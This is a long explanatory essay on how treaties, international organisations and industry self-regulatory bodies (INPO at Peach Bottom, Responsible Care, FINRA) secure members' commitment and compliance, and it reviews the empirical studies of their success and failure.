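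Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than the minimum they require. This suggests that the rule usually helps with an assurance problem and does little to deter free riding. A government can ratify early without worrying that it will be bound before enough others are. The League's Committee of Eighteen set a similar condition in 1935, when it agreed to ban oil exports to Italy only if enough suppliers took part.

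Another approach is to penalize countries for staying out. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 1999) gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and had reason to follow through because production would otherwise have moved to those countries. Richer members also helped pay poorer members' costs. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other members implicitly threatened to restrict its trade too.

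Even here, the treaty's design may explain only part of its success. Barrett argues that a ban was so valuable to industrial countries, relative to its cost, that each would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. He doubts that trade restrictions would work as well for climate change, because making almost any product releases greenhouse gases.

### Power, capacity and depth

In 1994 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that institutions have little effect of their own and mostly reflect the distribution of power. In his view, the strongest states create them to serve their own interests and ignore them when those interests change. He also argued that governments may refuse a deal that would benefit both sides because they worry that a rival will gain more.

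Keohane and Martin replied the next year that institutions do depend on power and interests, but that governments would hardly put so much effort into building them if they changed nothing. Institutions can supply information, make promises more believable and help members settle on one of several acceptable deals. They can also reassure governments that worry about relative gains by showing how gains are divided. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, accept that states are powerful competitors with no authority above them, but think this is why states might rationally agree to govern some things together.

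This dispute is hard to settle from individual cases. NATO's cost-sharing percentages for infrastructure may have changed how much small members were willing to pay. But the United States, the strongest member, also benefited from them, so Mearsheimer could say that it had used its power to get a good bargain.

A related dispute concerns why members break rules they have accepted. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that governments generally comply with treaties, and that when they do not, they are rarely cheating deliberately. More often the rule is unclear, the government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the necessary changes take time. Treaties rarely authorise sanctions, and members rarely use them. Chayes and Chayes therefore favoured clarifying the rules and helping governments that are struggling. The American officials who failed to send the Supreme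 War Council their projections for 1919 fit this account well, since their administration was in disarray.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance is high because most treaties require little. They called a treaty deep if it requires members to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Members have no reason to cheat on a shallow treaty, so only deep treaties need enforcement, and governments unwilling to provide it avoid making them.

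The European Union's defence benchmarks support Downs and his colleagues, since members met the benchmark that mostly helped their own armies and missed the one that required them to give something up. The evidence is less clear where the rule is vague, as with PESCO's commitment to raise defence budgets. Chayes and Chayes could call this unclear drafting, but governments may have chosen the wording because it required so little of them.

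Barrett thinks both sides neglect the freedom to stay out. In his model every member complies perfectly, but only three of ten countries join, and they achieve less than a third of the possible gain. A government can also leave a treaty it expects to break. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, when its emissions were well above its target. But a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left.

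Countries can also free ride when all of them are members, by agreeing to do too little. This may still be the best available deal. In the ten-country example, three full contributions produce a total gain of 45. If all ten countries each made 30% of a contribution, they would produce the same total and share it equally, and at 40% each the total would be 60. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) finds that countries will often do better with a treaty that everyone joins, even though it requires less of each. Barrett has to relax the usual assumptions about rationality to get this result, since each country could still gain by leaving if the others kept contributing.

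### Separating design from commitment

Reluctant governments tend to write weak mandates. If the body then achieves little, people may blame the mandate, even though the members' reluctance caused both its weakness and the poor result.

Suppose that 100 committed groups of countries and 100 reluctant ones each create a body. Eighty of the committed groups choose strict rules, but only 20 of the reluctant ones do. Suppose 70% of the committed groups succeed and 20% of the reluctant ones do, whatever rules they choose. The bodies with strict rules will then succeed 60% of the time and the others 30%. Strict rules will appear to double the chance of success, even though they have no effect.

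Strict rules can also look less effective than they are. If governments write them mainly when they expect cheating, the bodies with the strictest rules will have the hardest problems. Those bodies may then fail more often than others even if their rules help.

The most direct way to separate the effect of rules from the effect of commitment is to compare the same members before and after a rule change, while their commitment stays about the same. PESCO comes close, because it made a voluntary target for joint procurement binding. The data are incomplete, but they show no lasting rise in joint procurement afterwards. The change of command in 1918 is a worse test, because the German attack came between the old rules and the new ones.

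It also helps to compare two tasks that the same members carry out under different rules. NATO's forces and its infrastructure are a good pair, except that infrastructure brought extra benefits to the host countries. Another approach is to compare members whose commitment differs under the same rule, such as Lithuania and Belgium under the 2% guideline. This comparison shows that commitment mattered a great deal, but not whether a stricter rule would have made Belgium spend more.

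Another useful case is a body whose present members did not choose its rules, perhaps because they inherited them from an earlier organisation, though they may have kept the rules because the rules suited them. Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory by assigning rules at random, but students playing for small sums do not have the political and military concerns that governments do. For real bodies, researchers can at least measure members' commitment before they agree on a design, for instance from what each was already spending.

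### How governments might choose a design

In 2001 Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal set out a theory of rational design, which assumes that governments choose rules to suit the problem they face. Its main predictions include these:

| Feature of the body | When governments should choose it |
|---|---|
| Restricted membership | Members have strong reasons to free ride, or cannot tell who shares their aims |
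| Wide scope | Members disagree over how to divide the gains, so they need several issues to trade |
| A stronger central body | There are many members, or it is hard to see what each is doing |
| Fewer individual vetoes | There are many members |
| Extra votes for some | Some members contribute much more than others |
| Flexible terms | Future conditions are uncertain |

Restricting membership makes sense only if members can keep the benefits from outsiders. In the ten-country example, outsiders receive 6 each whatever the admission rules, so restricting membership would not help.

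Hooghe and colleagues likewise expect members to give up vetoes as a body grows, because unanimity becomes harder to reach. If each member independently accepts a proposal 95% of the time, it will pass unanimously about 60% of the time with ten members but only 21% of the time with thirty. They expect delegation to depend more on how many subjects the body covers, because someone has to organise a broad agenda and settle disputes. They also argue that countries whose people feel they belong to one community are more willing to sign open-ended agreements, while very different countries can still cooperate on a narrow task. Nationalist opposition at home can prevent a government from giving up authority even when doing so would be useful.

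Hawkins and colleagues argue that members are more likely to delegate as the benefits grow, and less likely when they want different things or when voting rules do not match their power. Members also have to control the body they delegate to. They can bind it with detailed rules, or give it discretion and watch it closely. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, for example, could choose which sites to visit, but constant pressure from the United States and other Security Council members left them little real independence.

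In the model in Awad and Riquelme's *International Coordination and the Informational Rationale for Delegation* (2022), by contrast, more disagreement makes countries more willing to delegate but also makes decisions harder to enforce. The two river countries can show why. Suppose Upstream wants to open its dams ten days before a reference date and Downstream ten days after it, but both lose if the openings are far apart. Let each country's loss be the average of two squared numbers: the days between its opening and its preferred date, and the days between the two openings.

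If each country decides alone, they open about three days either side of the reference date, at a cost of about 44 each. An agent that minimised their combined cost would have them open two days either side, at a cost of 40 each. But if one country obeyed, the other could cut its cost to 36 by opening four days from the reference date. If their preferred dates were twice as far apart, the gain from delegating would rise from about 4 to 18, and the gain from disobeying from 4 to 16. Whether disagreement leads to more delegation may therefore depend on whether members expect the agent's decisions to be followed.

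The model also gives reason to doubt that organisations always help members share information. Each country knows its own needs best and has a reason to exaggerate them, so it has to prove its sincerity by doing something expensive, such as subsidising the firms involved. The countries reveal the same amount with or without an agent, but they spend more on proving it when an agent decides, because the agent responds more to what it learns. If they are very uncertain about each other, they may do better without an agent. This applies only where the organisation cannot check the facts itself, so inspectors could change the result.

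Rational design also offers an explanation for informal organisations such as the G20, which have no binding treaty and little or no staff of their own. *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) counts 31 of these in 1975 and 179 in 2005, about a third of all intergovernmental organisations. The theory predicts that governments will prefer them for urgent or sensitive matters, and for small groups whose members have similar interests and little reason to cheat.

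Roger doubts that the problem alone determines a body's design. Organisations that deal with money laundering or banking vary in formality by region, although they face much the same problems. He argues that officials in powerful states often prefer an informal body because it leaves them free to run their own international work, and that politicians may choose one to get round opponents at home. If so, a body can have loose rules even when its members care a lot about its task.

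## Studies that compare many international organisations

Five North African countries founded the Arab Maghreb Union to integrate their economies. The union stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president. The Algerian government held a summit to revive it in 2001, but Morocco's foreign minister did not attend and the meeting collapsed. The members did not all meet again until 2012. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) points out that a widely used dataset nevertheless recorded the union as existing from its founding onwards.

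Researchers who compare many organisations can check whether cases like this are typical. But they first have to decide what counts as failure, and their measures differ widely.

### Survival and activity

Gray uses the term "zombie" for an organisation that keeps its offices open and continues to hold meetings but makes little progress on its mandate. She studied 70 organisations that promote free trade among their members and classified each one year by year from 1948 to 2013. For each group, she compared actual trade with a standard prediction based on the members' wealth, the distance between them and any common language, border or colonial history.

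An organisation counts as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It counts as a zombie if it stayed active but its members traded less than predicted, and as dead if a reference yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. Over the whole period, about 52% of the study's cases were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

The main weakness of this measure is that trade depends on much besides the organisation. An organisation can look healthy even when its members ignore their commitments, if their companies trade heavily anyway. The prediction is also an average over many pairs of countries, so some groups will fall below it even if their organisations work well. An organisation may also succeed at something other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade, but Gray notes that many observers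 consider its peacekeeping system the most effective in Africa.

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) measures whether organisations survive. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ended by 2015, after an average of 23 years. Successors replaced 61 of them, including the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with or joined another body, so nearly half passed their work on to other organisations. Governments dissolved 58 outright. The 48 that faded away through inactivity come closest to the case where members stop backing a body without saying so.

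Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimates imply that, at any given time, security organisations were about 1.8 times as likely as economic organisations to end without a successor or a merger, while technical and scientific ones were about half as likely. Organisations with more members lasted longer. However, for organisations that ended, she counted members at the end, so some may have been small because members had already left.

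Her test would miss most cases in which members withhold backing. She counts an organisation as dead through inactivity only after ten years without any sign of activity, so most zombies are among her survivors. She also left out voting rules, budgets and the independence of staff, because she thought nobody could compare them reliably across two centuries.

The two researchers seem to disagree about how conflict affects an organisation's survival. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations' deaths clustered around the world wars, and 29% of the organisations existing in the 1940s ended in that decade, compared with 5% in the 1980s. Gray found that military disputes between members made an organisation less likely to be dead and, in most of her models, more likely to be a zombie. Both could be right, since Gray's data start after 1945 and most disputes between members are much smaller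 than a world war. Gray suggests that rivals may found an organisation to prevent fighting and then neglect it.

Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some kinds of withdrawal speed up an organisation's death, but that the departure of a region's dominant power can instead prompt reform or lead countries to rejoin.

### Independent staff

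Gray attributes zombies to a lack of good staff with the freedom to act. She measured each secretariat's independence in practice using scores from 0 to 5 devised by the political scientist Yoram Haftel. She used the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its employees in the same city to estimate how easily the secretariat could recruit. Organisations with independent staff in attractive cities were more likely to be alive. The result for independence is less secure than the one for cities, because she could not distinguish the effect of independence from zero when she compared zombies with all other organisations together.

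In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall also argues for independence but thinks the main threat comes from the members. Governments found an organisation to pursue a common aim, but when circumstances change, they are tempted to use it for narrower national aims. Staff who control the agenda and have other sources of money can resist the governments.

He tested this on 53 organisations, most of them working on development, health, education, the environment or humanitarian aid. Five donor governments had rated them, mainly on whether they met their goals, controlled their costs and responded to the people they dealt with. Lall then scored each organisation's independence twice, once from its formal rules and once from what happened in practice, using financial accounts and a survey of the organisations' heads. Both scores covered the same six points:

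- whether staff propose policies
- whether staff draft the budget
- whether staff set the agenda for the governing body
- whether members decide by majority vote
- whether non-state donors contribute
- whether the organisation earns money of its own

Independence in practice was strongly associated with good ratings in five of Lall's six tests, while independence on paper had no statistically significant association with them in any. The correlation between the two kinds of independence was only 0.35. Lall reports that this correlation is not statistically significant, but by the usual test it would be with 53 organisations. Formal rules may therefore matter somewhat more for independence in practice than he suggests.

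His comparison of two UN food agencies in Rome shows how rules and practice can diverge. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has strong formal rules. Its director-general is supposed to propose policy, and members are supposed to decide most matters by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates propose the policies, and members nearly always decide by consensus. The World Food Programme (WFP), which delivers food aid, formally prefers consensus and allows a majority vote only if that fails, but its members do vote on sensitive matters. During the Cold War, its staff won approval for projects in Cuba and Vietnam that the United States disliked. In most of these cases, the Americans chose not to block the projects because they expected to lose a vote.

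Lall attributes the WFP's independence partly to its roughly 1,250 non-governmental partners, which lobby governments on its behalf, and partly to the technical difficulty of moving food quickly. Funding from non-state donors explains less of the difference between the WFP and the FAO, since it made up 15% of the WFP's contributions over a decade and 12% of the FAO's.

The two agencies also asked different things of their members. Rich food-producing countries feared that the FAO's early plans for a world food reserve would lower prices, whereas the WFP's food aid gave them an outlet for their surpluses. The WFP may have been freer because its members liked more of what it did. Lall accepts that freedom and performance affect each other, since governments gave the WFP more freedom as it succeeded and the FAO less as it struggled.

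His main result has a similar problem. If committed members are more likely to leave an organisation's staff alone, the staff's independence in practice partly reflects the members' commitment. The donors who supplied the ratings are also members or funders of many of these organisations, and may have given higher ratings to those that did what they wanted. Their ratings agreed fairly well with one another and with surveys that included developing countries, so a purely national bias is unlikely, but a shared bias is still possible.

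*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) extends the comparison to 54 institutions and six sets of ratings. The WFP ranks 11th and the FAO 44th. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, which is also a UN food agency in Rome with nearly universal membership, ranks 9th. Membership and subject therefore cannot by themselves explain such differences.

### Voting rules and enforcement

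In a 2022 study, Thomas Sommerer, Theresa Squatrito, Jonas Tallberg and Magnus Lundgren examined how formal design affected annual growth in the policy output of 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. They found that the effects of design features depend on one another. Access for outside groups such as charities and businesses helped an organisation produce decisions when its members had pooled more authority, and delegation helped when outsiders had more access.

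This measure could detect a member blocking decisions, but it would not show whether anyone carried out the decisions that were made. The Supreme War Council would have scored well in February 1918 for creating a general reserve, even though the reserve never received its divisions.

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, examined whether treaties had any effect in practice. Their team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, according to an article on the website of Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 quantitative evaluations. They combined the results of the 82 better ones statistically. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing norms and what governments expected of one another than through slower legal processes.

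Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice examined in the review that had the potential to make other kinds of treaty more effective. In their summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman write that these mechanisms "could lead to" better environmental treaties, among others. Their caution is appropriate because the governments that accept penalties may be the more committed ones. The review is also limited to treaties that somebody had evaluated, and it includes agreements that have no coordination body.

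### Comparing the findings

The table shows what each measure could reveal about members that hold back.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Withheld backing it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 70 economic organisations, 1948–2013 | Meetings, and trade compared with a prediction | A complete failure to meet; weak compliance, if it reduces trade |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 organisations founded 1815–2005 | Whether the organisation still exists | Abandonment, after ten years |
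| Lall | 53 organisations, mostly measured around 2011 | Donors' ratings, and staff independence | Interference with staff; poor results from any cause |
| Sommerer and co-authors | 30 organisations, 1980–2011 | Growth in policy output | Refusal to agree |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 224 evaluations of treaties | Whether treaties had their intended effects | Weak compliance, if it changes the outcome |

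None of them tracks all five kinds of backing, and information is the hardest to find in any of them.

The studies agree most closely on staff. Gray and Lall studied different organisations and measured success differently, but both found that staff independence in practice goes with better results. Sommerer and his colleagues found that delegation helps only under some conditions, but they studied formal rules, so the findings are compatible. Their results on voting suggest that pooling can help an organisation reach decisions, although members may hardly use a majority rule even when they have one, as at the FAO. Only Hoffman and colleagues tested enforcement across many agreements, so the case for enforcement depends heavily on one review.

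Hoffman and colleagues found that trade and finance treaties work, while well over a third of Gray's cases were zombies. Both findings could be right, because Gray compared members' trade with a prediction, while treaty evaluations try to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. A trade agreement could raise trade between two poor, badly connected countries and still leave it below Gray's prediction. Evaluators may also have studied prominent agreements more than obscure ones.

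### Did members choose the outcome?

All five studies face the problem that members who choose a design may already differ in commitment. Gray argues that governments would hardly rent a building and hire staff for an organisation they expected to fail. This is not very convincing, since governments might want to look active at little cost. She also accounted for how similarly members voted at the United Nations, but countries can vote alike and still be unwilling to pay.

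Her best evidence on this point comes from the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM. Its founders put the secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to honour the country's prime minister. Guyana ranked 43rd in the world for income per person in 1960, but it later became one of the poorest countries in the Western Hemisphere. Georgetown became dangerous, and the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. The founders could not have chosen the city to weaken the organisation. However, Guyana's decline also weakened one of the members, and the others could have moved the secretariat.

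Lall tried to separate the effect of staff independence from that of members' commitment statistically. Technical work gives staff more independence because governments find it hard to judge. If technical work affects performance only in this way, comparing technical and non-technical organisations shows the effect of independence. The results supported his argument, but he concedes that nobody can verify the assumption, which would be wrong if success is easier to demonstrate in technical work, as it may be.

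These methods make it more plausible that capable, independent staff help, though the evidence is weaker than observing the same members under two sets of rules would provide. They provide much less evidence about whether reluctant members would ever allow an organisation to have such staff.

### Blocked budgets and unpaid dues

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) would probably pass a simple test of survival. It has 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and decides by consensus. In March 2022, a month after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia blocked an extension of the OSCE's monitoring mission there, and the mission had to close. The states also failed to agree on annual budgets for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Delegates still met, and the organisation ran on temporary funding tied to its last agreed budget.

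A better way to describe such a body is to compare its meetings and output with its own past, as Gray (2026) does in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*. Steady meetings with falling output suggest stagnation. Gray then asks whether members are unwilling to authorise action or staff lack the capacity to carry it out. More staff would not have saved the Ukraine mission, because Russia's refusal was enough to end it.

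Members may still have a reason to keep a stagnant organisation. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation lost its main purpose in the 1950s as the American aid it coordinated wound down. Its members kept meeting but achieved less, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which took on economic policy, statistics and reviews of members' performance. Creating a new organisation might have been harder.

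Unpaid dues might be an earlier sign of decline than a missed meeting. In her 2018 article, Gray describes dying organisations whose members stop paying and send fewer and more junior delegates. But governments also use money as leverage over organisations they intend to keep. From 1980, rich countries reduced, delayed or withheld contributions to the FAO because they opposed developing countries' demands for more food aid and field programmes. None of the five studies tracks arrears from year to year, so they cannot show how often unpaid dues lead to collapse or how often members eventually pay.

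A body that raises its own money is less exposed to this. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, only three of the twelve European organisations that existed in 1914 survived the First World War and its aftermath, and two of them were the Rhine and Danube commissions. The Danube commission collected dues from ships and issued binding rules without asking its members to approve each one. Its independence was probably not the only reason it survived, because the governments along both rivers badly wanted them open to trade, and the victors expelled Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from the Danube commission after the war.

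## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power, chemicals and finance

Companies also create coordination bodies, and a few of these can punish a member more severely than most intergovernmental organisations can. A self-regulatory organisation is a body, run or funded by an industry, that sets and polices rules for that industry's firms. In the United States, nuclear operators founded one in 1979, chemical companies began a self-regulation programme in 1989, and stockbrokers have had such a body since the 1930s.

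### Nuclear operators as hostages

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and shares in electricity companies fell across the country. Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes its first chairman as saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) traces the idea for INPO to a panel that President Jimmy Carter set up after the accident.

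Every company that runs an American nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The insurer that the utilities jointly own requires membership, though no law does. INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other utilities to watch each plant at work. In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The team reports its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

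INPO does not publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives of all its members at their annual meeting. An executive whose plant has a 5 has to sit among people who know that an accident there could close their own plants. The insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can read the inspection reports at the plants.

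Confidential inspections may encourage plant staff to speak more freely, but they also prevent people living near a plant from finding out that others in the industry think it is badly run.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with the Philadelphia Electric Company over its plant at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, were a test of how much pressure INPO could put on a member. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988). Pate had INPO's reputation to protect, but he attached many of the original reports and letters.

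After an inspection in December 1984, INPO first told the company's top executives that the plant was getting worse. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". The executives were defensive. Pate wrote again, sent a team back to check on progress and met the two most senior executives in private. In late 1986 the rating improved to 4.

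On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised their supervision for more than two years, but its inspectors had not discovered the sleeping. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional, and the engineers went to the NRC after managers failed to act on their complaints.

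The company kept resisting INPO after both reactors were shut down. It asked INPO for a panel of industry advisers, then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. The plan mostly blamed the operators. INPO inspected again in September and returned the rating to 5. In December the company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation, and relented only when Pate insisted on INPO's "inherent right to know the relevant facts". Witnesses had described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

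Pate then bypassed the executives and told the board that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and that nobody at head office seemed to have answered for it. He asked the company to give copies of his letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the chairman of the NRC. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), Austin resigned as president on 3 February. The NRC voted to let the plant reopen in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* puts the shutdown's cost to the company at about $250 million, mostly for repairs and replacement power.

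### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's crisis came in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little on its own to improve public opinion.

In October 1989 the chemical industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. The association had about 180 member firms in the late 1990s. Members had to take part in the programme, but chemical companies did not have to join the association. The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and none of them set a limit on pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*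 (2000) that a company could satisfy the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

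King and Lenox tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

American plants must report how much they release of each chemical on a government list. King and Lenox used the 246 chemicals that stayed on the list throughout the study period and weighted them by toxicity. They based each weight on the smallest spill of the chemical that a plant must report as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of the most toxic chemicals counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

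Large plants usually emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit in each year and each branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size.

Members started out dirtier than similar firms outside the programme, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. The gap was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. King and Lenox also looked at total emissions, without comparing each plant to its peers. On this measure, the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members but by only about 2 for members. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly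 half over the period, so members were also getting cleaner.

King and Lenox suggest that some firms joined to hide poor environmental records, because the programme made clean and dirty companies look alike to outsiders. They are more confident that the programme did not speed up members' improvement than that it slowed their improvement. When they examined whether firms changed after joining or leaving, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, though few firms joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members.

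Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, object that King and Lenox relied on plants' own reports of changes in output, which were inconsistent. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. They also tried to account for the fact that firms chose whether to join. For example, if local rules force a company to clean up in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for it. Those rules do not directly affect its plant in Louisiana, so that plant's emissions can help show the effect of membership.

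With this method they found no reduction in pollution relative to output at members' plants. Some of their estimates showed an increase of 7–9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, and the estimate they eventually published was an increase of nearly 16%.

The same two economists found much better results for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method gave a fall of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion, unlike routine emissions, damages the company's own plant and makes the news.

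### After outside certification

The association later made the programme stricter. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the programme's vice president, Yosie, replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members also needed certification from an outside auditor. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification*, companies must renew their certificates every three years, and auditors visit both headquarters and plants.

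The change allows a before-and-after comparison of largely the same companies. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) follows 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds that, on average, certification had no detectable effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examines 1,136 plants over the same years and finds no significant effect on accidents either.

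These results do not rule out a small improvement, or a large one at a few plants. The scope of the audits helps explain them. Auditors certify that a company has a system for setting goals and working towards them, and a company can run such a system well while choosing modest goals.

### Brokers and the power to expel

American stockbrokers have much less choice about self-regulation. A 1938 law allowed them to form associations under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Brokers could at first stay out of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), but its members could refuse to sell to outsiders at trade discounts, which made membership valuable. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every broker dealing with the public. In 2007 the NASD merged with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to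 form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The planners of a standards authority for AI have modelled their proposal on FINRA.

FINRA writes rules for about 3,300 brokerage firms, and its own staff inspect the firms. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar an individual from the business, and it publishes these penalties. If a firm refuses to hand over documents, as the nuclear utility Philadelphia Electric did with its investigation, FINRA can expel the firm for that alone.

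Expulsion is a more reliable penalty than a fine. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines, so a firm that leaves the brokerage industry may never pay. A firm that wants to stay has little choice but to pay, because FINRA can expel it if it doesn't, and an expelled firm generally cannot keep dealing with the public.

The SEC supervises FINRA closely. It approves most rule changes before they take effect, inspects FINRA's work and can cancel or reduce a penalty on appeal. A firm that loses at the SEC can go to court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges were concerned that a private body could otherwise put a company out of business before any government official had considered the case.

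### Why some firms comply

| | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nuclear operators, as a condition of insurance | Members of the trade association | Nearly all brokers dealing with the public, by law |
| Who inspects | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | The company itself, and from 2005 an outside auditor | FINRA staff |
| Who sees the results | The company, other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator | The company and the association | The firm and FINRA, with penalties made public |
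| What a firm risks by refusing | Pressure from peers, an appeal to its board and a report to the regulator | Loss of membership, in principle | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Public authority behind it | The NRC, which can close a plant | None with a formal role | The SEC, which approves rules and reviews penalties |

A shared reputation gives firms a reason to found such a body, but it does not ensure that they obey it. Barnett and King studied how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical businesses. An accident at one firm hurt the others' share prices more after Bhopal, and less once Responsible Care began. If the favourable findings on accidents are correct, investors may have been right to think members had become safer. But the association also spent millions on advertising, and King and Lenox note that a trade association can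 protect its members "by working to influence perception rather than the problem itself".

Nuclear operators had less opportunity than chemical companies to free ride on their industry's reputation because there were far fewer of them and regulation limited competition between them. Advertising would also have done little to restore that reputation after a second meltdown.

Insurance seems to have had little effect at Peach Bottom. In November 1984 the plant's operator had told INPO to send its insurer every inspection report, so the insurer was entitled to see the bad ratings as they arrived. A higher premium was probably small compared with the cost of changing how the company was run. Refusing to insure the plant would have been a much stronger threat, because the NRC requires operators to carry insurance. But the utilities own the insurer, and they may have been reluctant to set that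 precedent.

Outside inspection gave INPO accurate information about Peach Bottom's management, but the company ignored the findings. Certification also brought outsiders into chemical companies, but it had no measurable effect. Inspection probably helps only when inspectors examine what matters and somebody will act on what they find.

The regulator's power to close a plant explains more of what happened. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice disclosed its assessments to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC then inspected the plant and ordered it to shut. At Peach Bottom, however, the NRC ordered the shutdown nine months before Pate's letter. The NRC's earlier criticism had also failed. In June 1986 it complained of the managers' "defensive attitude", and in November its chairman met the chief executive in private. The company began to replace its leaders only when it could not run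 the plant without the NRC's permission.

After the shutdown, INPO still helped by telling the board that reorganising the same managers would not solve the problem, which its engineers could judge better than most directors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to answer questions about INPO's criticism of the restart plan while it was deciding whether to let the plant reopen, so Pate's letter carried a threat that his earlier ones had lacked.

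INPO's effect on the whole industry is harder to measure. Its leaders told a presidential commission in 2010 that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports, and the political scientist Joseph Rees also judged it highly successful. But every operator joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

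### The case for and against

Supporters of self-regulation argue that an industry knows its own operations better than a government does and can set standards above the legal minimum. Engineers who run reactors can spot bad habits at another company's plant even when those habits break no rule. The firms also pay for the inspections, which helps where a regulator would otherwise need thousands more staff.

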